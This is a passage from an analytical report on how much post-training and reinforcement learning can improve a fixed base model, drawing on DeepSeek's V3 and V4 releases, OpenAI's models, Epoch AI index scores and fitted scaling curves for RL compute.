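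The loss of variety on GSM8K fits the arithmetic experiments. The three collections include millions of problems modelled on GSM8K's training questions, so the later training was on a kind of problem that pretraining had covered thoroughly. On recent AIME problems, which are much harder, the same training improved first-attempt accuracy little or not at all, but it raised pass@64.

### Post-training without any pretraining

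In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) skipped pretraining and trained randomly initialized networks with Qwen2.5's architecture directly on worked solutions. Some models trained on 3.2 million mathematics questions and others on about 2.6 million programming examples. Each run used about 100 billion tokens.

For comparison, they gave the same fine-tuning to the actual Qwen2.5 base models, which Alibaba had pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. They also tuned versions with only 10 billion tokens of general web text as pretraining. These are some of the first-attempt scores, in per cent:

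| | Random weights | 10 billion tokens | Full pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 1.5B model | 74.4 | 70.4 | 90.1 |
| MATH-500, 14B model | 79.2 | 88.0 | 92.5 |
| Competition mathematics, 1.5B model | 24.7 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| Competition mathematics, 14B model | 29.0 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| LiveCodeBench V6, 1.5B model | 33.6 | 30.2 | 47.4 |
| LiveCodeBench V6, 14B model | 48.5 | 52.0 | 57.8 |

The competition scores are averages over four contests from 2024 and 2025, and LiveCodeBench consists of competitive programming problems. Hassid and colleagues put the gap between models starting from random weights and fully pretrained models at 8 to 20 per cent, but in their results it is about 9 to 21 percentage points. The gap is substantial in competition mathematics, where the models without pretraining scored only 54 to 65 per cent as much as the pretrained ones.

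Even so, the scores are surprisingly high for models that had never been trained on ordinary text. They rule out the claim that supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions can only elicit abilities the base model already has, since a network with random weights has none. They also show that a small amount of general pretraining can greatly help a large model, as 10 billion tokens closed 84 per cent of the gap in competition mathematics for the 14B model.

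But the training solutions came from stronger models. DeepSeek R1 and QwQ wrote the mathematics solutions, while R1 wrote the programming solutions and QwQ checked them. Both teachers had been extensively pretrained, and the student learned its English, arithmetic and methods from their answers. The experiment therefore shows that a model can do without its own pretraining if it can copy extensively pretrained models. It doesn't show how anyone could have produced those solutions without pretraining, or how a developer with the strongest model could keep improving it this way.

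Hassid and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning could not have replaced the teachers, because a network with random weights would almost never earn a reward. Yuan and colleagues point to AlphaZero, which learned Go from scratch and beat human experts, but one player wins every game of Go, so even random play earns some rewards.

The skills did not transfer between subjects. Models tuned on mathematics scored almost zero in programming, and vice versa. The fully pretrained models did just as badly. Before any tuning, the pretrained 7B model scored 4.2 per cent on MATH-500 under strict marking and 61.8 per cent when the researchers accepted answers in any format. After tuning on programming, it scored 0.1 per cent. Some of this drop may reflect format, since a model trained only to write programs may not put a number in a box. Either way, pretraining on 18 trillion tokens did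 not prevent the drop. The experiment did not test mixing subjects during post-training, as most developers do.

### How far small models inform large ones

Zhang and colleagues think their results explain why researchers disagree about reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found no gain in breadth on mathematics and coding, which pretraining covers heavily, while several teams that did find a gain used artificial tasks that pretraining barely covers. This probably explains part of the disagreement, but Yue's base model still had room to improve on new competition problems, and reinforcement learning added almost nothing there.

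Perhaps too few of the training problems were at the right level. Or competition problems may be hard in a different way. A word problem with 15 operations needs the same skills as one with 10, used more times. A hard competition problem may require an idea that the model has never used, and the experiments with new strategies suggest that reinforcement learning rarely supplies one.

Evidence from larger models supports the findings about combining skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of mathematics problems, joined so that solving the second required the answer to the first, and then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69.4 per cent after training on the pairs, compared with 40.3 per cent after training on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4 and 58.5 per cent.

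Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, tested whether a result from a small model also held for Qwen3-4B. After reinforcement learning in a made-up system of symbol rules, the small model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers helped at first, but the gains levelled off. They then trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, it found valid short solutions that its starting version rarely found in 1,024. Qwen3 may have seen similar problems in pretraining, but the match with the controlled experiment makes simple recall a less likely explanation.

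Specific outcomes are less likely to carry over from smaller models to larger ones. When Zhao and colleagues pretrained their 1-billion-parameter model on the same mixture as the small one, reinforcement learning favoured ordinary language instead of TinyGSM's programs, even though ordinary language was initially the rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM. In Hassid's experiment, 10 billion tokens of pretraining helped the 14B model but left the 1.5B model worse off than if it had started from random weights.

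The 1 per cent threshold for a new context is especially hard to extrapolate to larger training runs. In Zhang's experiment, it meant 100 million tokens. If the threshold depends on the share of the data, Olmo 3 32B would need 55 billion tokens, far more than most specialised subjects could supply. If it depends on the absolute amount, 100 million tokens would be easy to add in mid-training, and the OctoThinker results on Llama suggest that additions at that stage can work. The experiment used only one model size and one length of pretraining, so it can't show which is true.

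## Successive models built on one base at DeepSeek and OpenAI

A company's releases can show how long its products keep improving before it pretrains a new base model, which small experiments can't show. The best-documented case is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. It released DeepSeek-V3-Base in December 2024, built new models on it for about a year, and then pretrained two new bases for DeepSeek-V4. OpenAI's releases over the same period may follow a similar pattern, but OpenAI has disclosed far less about their base models.

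### A year of releases from DeepSeek-V3-Base

DeepSeek-V3-Base is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it uses only some of its parameters for each token (37 billion of 671 billion). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek first tested how much reinforcement learning alone could improve this base. It trained R1-Zero with GRPO and no supervised examples, rewarding correct answers and adherence to a fixed format. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how the model began to reflect on its work and try alternative approaches, although its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek then alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning to make R1, which it released in January 2025. It released an updated version, R1-0528, in May, and V3.1 and V3.2 later that year.

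Epoch AI scores most of these releases on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. For comparison, the highest score overall has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

| Release | Date | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 128.6–135.6 |
| R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |
| V3, updated | March 2025 | 137.1 | 134.0–138.7 |
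| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 142.0 | 140.0–143.4 |
| V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 145.0 | 142.5–146.8 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 144.8–147.7 |

DeepSeek gained 13.4 points in just over eleven months, about the same pace as the frontier. If "soon" means within a few months, this case contradicts the claim that progress on a single base model soon stalls.

But half of that gain came in the first month, with R1. From R1 to V3.2, DeepSeek's tuned models on the old base improved by just under 8 points a year, more slowly than the field. R1 was 3.0 points below the best model of its time, OpenAI's o1, while V3.2 was 6.6 points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Competitors may have had newer bases or spent more on post-training, and we can't tell which from the index.

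The first jump may also understate what post-training added, because DeepSeek had already tuned V3 with reasoning distilled from its R1 series as well as with older methods.

### How much the base changed along the way

DeepSeek changed the base during that year. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes two stages of continued pretraining, starting from the base of V3.1-Terminus, the last version of V3.1. The first stage trained a small new component on 2.1 billion tokens, with the rest of the model frozen. The second trained the whole model on 943.7 billion tokens. Together they used about 6 per cent as many tokens as V3's original 14.8 trillion.

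DeepSeek added a new component to V3.2 to reduce the computation needed to process long inputs. In a standard model, each token draws on every token before it, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. V3.2's component selects 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one, and the model uses only those.

This technically produced a new base. To test whether it was also better, DeepSeek gave the old and new bases the same post-training and compared the resulting models, V3.1-Terminus and the experimental V3.2-Exp. The two performed similarly on standard benchmarks and had closely matched ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher on one independent test of reasoning over long documents, but overall the 946 billion extra training tokens left the model about as capable as before, perhaps because they came from the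 same data mixture DeepSeek had used to extend V3.1's context.

The later gain from V3.2-Exp to V3.2 therefore probably came from post-training, though at 1.5 points it is within the margin of error. The cause of the 3-point difference between R1-0528 and V3.2-Exp is less clear, because V3.1 had received its own long-context training, whose effect DeepSeek's comparison doesn't isolate.

A base model can also help post-training without scoring higher on benchmarks. The V3.2 team considers ordinary attention a substantial obstacle to effective post-training, because reinforcement learning requires the model to write many long answers. If each answer takes less compute, the same compute budget allows more training.

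### How DeepSeek's spending on post-training grew

DeepSeek greatly increased its post-training compute over this period. V3's pretraining took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, extending its context took 119,000, and its post-training took only 5,000. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning then took 100,000. DeepSeek says that V3.2's post-training exceeded 10 per cent of the pretraining cost.

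| Model | Post-training, GPU-hours | Share of V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | 100,000 | 3.75% |
| V3.2 | more than about 266,000 | more than 10% |

The last GPU-hour figure is inferred by assuming that DeepSeek measured the 10 per cent against V3's original pretraining run. If so, post-training compute grew more than fiftyfold in a year. V3's post-training figure is misleadingly low, because it can't include the GPU-hours spent training the R1 models that V3 learned from.

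For V3.2, much of this effort went into specialist models, which DeepSeek made by training separate copies of the V3.2 base in six fields: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agentic tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. (In an agentic task, the model uses tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, over many steps.) DeepSeek then used the specialists to generate training data for a single general model. That model performed slightly worse than each specialist in that specialist's field until further reinforcement learning closed the gap. DeepSeek also generated over 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 prompts for agentic work.

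This is distillation from teachers built on the student's own base model. The Olmo team used solutions from models that other companies had pretrained, whereas DeepSeek trained most of its own teachers with reinforcement learning. A frontier developer with no stronger model to copy could do the same.

DeepSeek also used the V3.2 base to test longer reasoning. It trained a variant, V3.2-Speciale, only on reasoning data and with a smaller penalty for long answers. The team reports gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and International Olympiad in Informatics, two contests for school students. Much of this may be due to longer answers, but the result is still striking because the base's main pretraining had finished a year earlier.

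Some of the team's other comparisons look generous. It describes V3.2 as comparable to GPT-5, but Epoch AI's index puts it 3.5 points lower.

The team also said open models were falling behind proprietary ones because of inefficient attention, too little spending on post-training and weak performance on agentic tasks. It did not list a shortage of pretraining among the causes. Less than five months later, DeepSeek released V4 with new bases, so it had presumably been planning or running that pretraining while still improving the old base.

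### Reinforcement learning on a small base or copying from a large one

R1 also let DeepSeek compare two ways to improve a smaller model. The company could apply reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base, or fine-tune that base on reasoning generated by R1.

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) summarises the finding that models distilled from R1 outperformed small models given the same reinforcement learning as R1. The distilled versions of Qwen 32B and Llama 70B also beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematical reasoning.

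The smaller base's network was evidently capable of better reasoning than its own reinforcement learning produced, since it reasoned better after training on enough examples. A similar kind of training did produce that reasoning in the 671-billion-parameter base, which supports the ordering claim.

The comparison between the two small models is uneven, however, because it leaves out the cost of training R1. A longer or better-designed run might also have narrowed the gap, as the ProRL team argued about short runs in general.

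The R1 team suggested that improving the strongest model may require stronger base models as well as more reinforcement learning.

### New bases for DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. It pretrained the smaller model, Flash, on 32 trillion tokens and the larger one, Pro, on 33 trillion (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The report also compares both base models with V3.2's base model under the same conditions. The compute figures below are 6 × active parameters × tokens, so they leave out some of the computation needed to process long texts.

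| | V3.2 base | V4-Flash base | V4-Pro base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Pretraining compute, FLOP | at least 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
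| BigCodeBench (programming) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |
| LongBench-V2 (long documents) | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

V4-Flash beat the V3.2 base on most of DeepSeek's tests with under three quarters of the compute. DeepSeek attributes this to better data, architecture and optimisation. V4-Pro used nearly three times as much compute as the V3.2 base and improved most on factual knowledge, where its score almost doubled. But the V3.2 base scored highest of the three on BigCodeBench, so which base is better again depends on the test.

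DeepSeek changed its post-training as well. It still trained specialists with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, but it replaced the final stage of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. In this method, the student writes its own answer. At each token, a specialist provides the probabilities that it would have given to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The quantity to minimise is:

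loss = sum over specialists of w × KL(student ‖ specialist)

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. The weight on each specialist is w, and DeepSeek used more than ten specialists. The student gets feedback on every token of its own attempts, which gives it far more information than a single right-or-wrong reward at the end.

Because the base and the recipe changed together, comparing V3.2 with V4 doesn't isolate the effect of either one. Comparing Flash with Pro is more informative. DeepSeek pretrained them on similar amounts of data and gave them the same kind of post-training, but Pro has almost four times as many active parameters. These are their scores after tuning, with the maximum amount of reasoning:

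| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 34.1 | 57.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 86.2 | 87.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 88.1 | 90.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 34.8 | 37.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| HMMT February 2026 (mathematics contest) | 94.8 | 95.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 56.9 | 67.9 |

The larger base led on all of these tests, as the ordering claim predicts. On factual questions, the gap was 25 points between the bases and 24 between the tuned models, so post-training did little to supply the facts that the smaller base lacked. This comparison is rough because the bases were given 25 worked examples for this test. On mathematics and coding contests, the two tuned models were almost level, although scores near 95 per cent leave little room for a difference. Pro's advantage was larger on long computer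 tasks.

Much of the models' performance in mathematics comes from longer reasoning. Without it, Pro scored 31.7 per cent on the HMMT contest and Flash scored 40.8. With the maximum amount, they scored 95.2 and 94.8. Each model's weights stayed the same, but the limit on text rose from 8,000 tokens to 384,000. In line with Ord's argument, the gain probably depends on both the reinforcement learning and the extra computation.

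### What happened after the change of base

DeepSeek's score on Epoch AI's index rose only slightly when it changed base models, then rose more with later versions of V4. V4-Pro scored 149.2 at its release in April 2026, 2.8 points above V3.2. A version of V4-Flash from 31 July scored 154.4. A version of V4-Pro from 13 August, less than four months after the original, scored 155.2, a gain of 5.9 points.

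Judging by the names, DeepSeek appears to have kept the V4 bases and improved the post-training. If so, the gain from a new base can take months to appear, because developers have to learn how to tune it. Studies that compare models only at release could miss some of that gain, since the old base's last score and the new base's first score may come from post-training recipes at different stages of refinement.

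By the calculation above, the base of the July version of Flash took less pretraining compute than V3's, yet this version scored almost 8 points higher than V3.2 did after a year of post-training on the V3 line. A bigger pretraining run can't explain that, but better pretraining data or better post-training might. Separating these explanations would require applying the April 2026 post-training recipe to the V3.2 base, and DeepSeek has not published such an experiment.

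DeepSeek has since pretrained a new base model on both text and images, introduced in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026). It uses far fewer active parameters than V4-Pro's base, but DeepSeek reports that the two perform comparably.

The team also measured bits per byte, the average amount of information a model needs to predict each byte of unseen text. The new base had the lowest figure, which is the best, on every set of text tested. DeepSeek takes this as a sign of "greater potential to serve as a strong base-model". The measure is useful because it doesn't reward practice at multiple-choice questions or a particular answer format. However, the team hasn't shown that it predicts how well a base will respond to reinforcement learning. All of these tests were internal.

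DeepSeek spent a year improving models on one base, then introduced three new bases within about five months. A company might do this if post-training kept improving models but new bases were still worth the cost. It might also do this because it wanted cheaper models, and both 2026 reports strongly emphasize efficiency.

### What is and isn't known about OpenAI's bases

OpenAI may provide a more dramatic example, but it has not said which base models it used for o1, o3 and GPT-5.

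| Model | Release | Epoch AI's score | What is public about the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | OpenAI's own; size and data undisclosed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Not named; GPT-4o's base is a common guess |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | A new and larger pretraining run |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Not named; GPT-4o's base is a common guess |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Not named |

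If o1 and o3 did start from GPT-4o's base, post-training and longer reasoning added 18 points in eleven months. GPT-4.5, which had a larger base but no long chain of reasoning, scored only 9 points above GPT-4o. On this reading, OpenAI's models correspond to three cells of the table of invented scores near the start of this report: an older base with an early recipe (GPT-4o), a newer base with an early recipe (GPT-4.5), and the older base with a later recipe (o3). As in that table, the later recipe raised scores more than the newer base did.

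OpenAI never released a model that combined GPT-4.5's base with o3's post-training, so we can't say whether the larger base would have led again after equal tuning. GPT-4.5's low score is therefore poor evidence that larger bases have stopped helping.

OpenAI may also not have built o3 on the original GPT-4o base. Two days before o3, it released GPT-4.1, which, like GPT-4o, doesn't write a long chain of reasoning. GPT-4.1 scored 137.5, almost the same as GPT-4.5, so by April 2025 OpenAI could make a much better non-reasoning model than GPT-4o. If GPT-4.1 had a newer base, and o3 shared it, about half of the 18 points could come from the base. If GPT-4.1 improved through better post-training, the original reading still holds. DeepSeek's March 2025 update to V3 gained 4 points in three months, so better post-training could plausibly explain at least part of GPT-4.1's gain over GPT-4o.

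Epoch AI separately estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 scored 12 points higher. If the estimate is right, this is good evidence that capability can rise without a larger total training run. It isn't evidence that GPT-5 reused an old base, because OpenAI could have pretrained a smaller network on better data, as DeepSeek did with V4-Flash.

Epoch AI's wider trend has the same ambiguity. Epoch AI finds that the best scores rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 points a year once reasoning models appeared. The timing suggests that reinforcement learning and longer answers caused the faster growth. But developers were also improving their base models during this period, and each trend line is a simple fit to a small number of record-setting models (10 and 13). For simplicity, Epoch AI also counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning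 model, including some that are not, such as GPT-4.1.

### How far reinforcement learning compute can grow

Some of the fastest recent growth in reinforcement learning compute cannot continue indefinitely. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for o3's reinforcement learning as for o1's, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Such increases were possible because reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of the companies' training budgets.

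Suppose pretraining uses an amount of compute P and reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent of that. Reinforcement learning can grow a hundredfold before it matches pretraining:

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute |
|---|---|
| 0.01 P | 1.01 P |
| 0.1 P | 1.1 P |
| P | 2 P |
| 10 P | 11 P |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises total compute by only 9 per cent, and a hundredfold increase about doubles it. The next tenfold increase requires 5.5 times as much total compute. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as the company's overall budget. Diverting money from pretraining helps little, because once the two use equal compute, giving up pretraining entirely would only double the compute for reinforcement learning.

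A company that starts at 1 per cent and grows tenfold per generation uses up this easy growth in two generations. DeepSeek has probably used most of it already. R1-Zero's 3.75 per cent left room for a 27-fold increase, while V3.2's post-training, at more than 10 per cent, leaves room for less than a tenfold one. These shares are based on GPU-hours and cost, so there may be more room if compute is measured in arithmetic operations. Nobody outside OpenAI knows o3's share.

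The limit on compute does not directly limit progress, because a company can also get more from the same compute by improving its methods. How much more depends on the shape of the learning curve.

### Fitted curves and what moves their ceiling

Khatri and colleagues set out to measure that curve. They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning runs, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems, tested the model on them every 100 steps with 16 answers each, and fitted this S-shaped curve to the average share of correct answers:

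R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling the score approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the score has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point.

The curve predicted later results well. In the longest run, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the model's scores stayed close to the prediction up to 100,000. With their final recipe, ScaleRL, the estimated ceiling was 0.61, and three separate runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02.

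A ceiling of 0.61 could mean that the base has reached its limit, but several changes that left the base alone also moved the ceiling:

| Change | Effect on the estimated ceiling |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different loss function (CISPO or GSPO in place of DAPO's) | Rose by a large margin |
| Larger batches of problems | Rose, though early progress was slower |
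| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Rose, though early progress was slower |
| More answers per problem, with fewer problems per batch | Hardly changed |
| A larger model | Rose substantially |

During reinforcement learning, one program writes the answers and another updates the weights. Because of rounding, the two compute slightly different probabilities for each token, which distorts the updates. A team that saw its scores level off at 0.52, as in the first row, might have concluded that it needed a better base model when it needed more precise arithmetic.

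But good recipes seem to reach similar ceilings. When Khatri and colleagues reversed ScaleRL's design choices one at a time, most versions differed mainly in how quickly they approached the ceiling. Even reversing the choice of loss function made little difference to the ceiling when the other choices were kept. This suggests that much of the benefit of a better recipe comes from avoiding mistakes, and that a team that has already fixed them can't expect to keep raising the ceiling in the same way.

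Changing the model had a larger effect. The researchers applied ScaleRL to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters and 16 experts. It had a much higher performance ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and outperformed that model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls model size the most influential of the four ways of scaling up that the ScaleRL study examined.

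This strongly supports the ordering claim, although the two models probably differ in pretraining data as well as size. It also fits the stall claim better than most of the DeepSeek evidence does, because the equation predicts that progress will level off for a fixed model and fixed training data. A developer could get past the ceiling with new problems or a better base. Khatri and colleagues leave the question of how the ceiling rises with pretraining compute to future work.

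The ceiling also applies only to problems like those in training. With small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving while scores on the held-back problems kept rising, so the curve can overstate the benefit of training. Because the curve measures average accuracy, it can't settle the pass@k dispute.

### Whether the ceiling is really there

More recent work has questioned whether developers will ever reach the flat part of the curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), published in October 2026, points out that the plateau usually appears only late in training, far beyond what most teams can afford. Several other studies have therefore used a simpler law:

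R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C / C_ref)

Here R₀ is the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and b sets how many points each tenfold increase in compute adds. This gain is the same at every level of compute, so the formula has no ceiling.

Both laws fit the observed data almost perfectly. Both also predicted mathematics scores reliably up to about twice the compute used for the fit, though the predictions were less accurate for coding and planning. Unfortunately, doubling the compute is not enough to tell the laws apart. If B is 2, which is about what Khatri and colleagues found for ScaleRL, and we draw a straight line with the same slope through the curve's midpoint, the two laws give these shares of the S-curve's total gain:

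| Compute, relative to C_mid | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 15% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 85% |
| 4 | 94% | 119% |
| 10 | 99% | 165% |

At twice the midpoint, the two predictions differ by only 5 percentage points, which ordinary training noise could hide. At ten times the midpoint, the model has almost stopped improving under one prediction and has gained well over half as much again under the other. A developer whose scores are still rising steadily can't yet tell which law the scores are following.

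Even the more optimistic law implies that progress will slow once reinforcement learning is no longer a small share of total compute. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds 10 points, raising it from 1 to 10 per cent of pretraining compute requires 9 per cent more total compute. Gaining another 10 points by raising it from parity with pretraining to ten times as much requires 450 per cent more.
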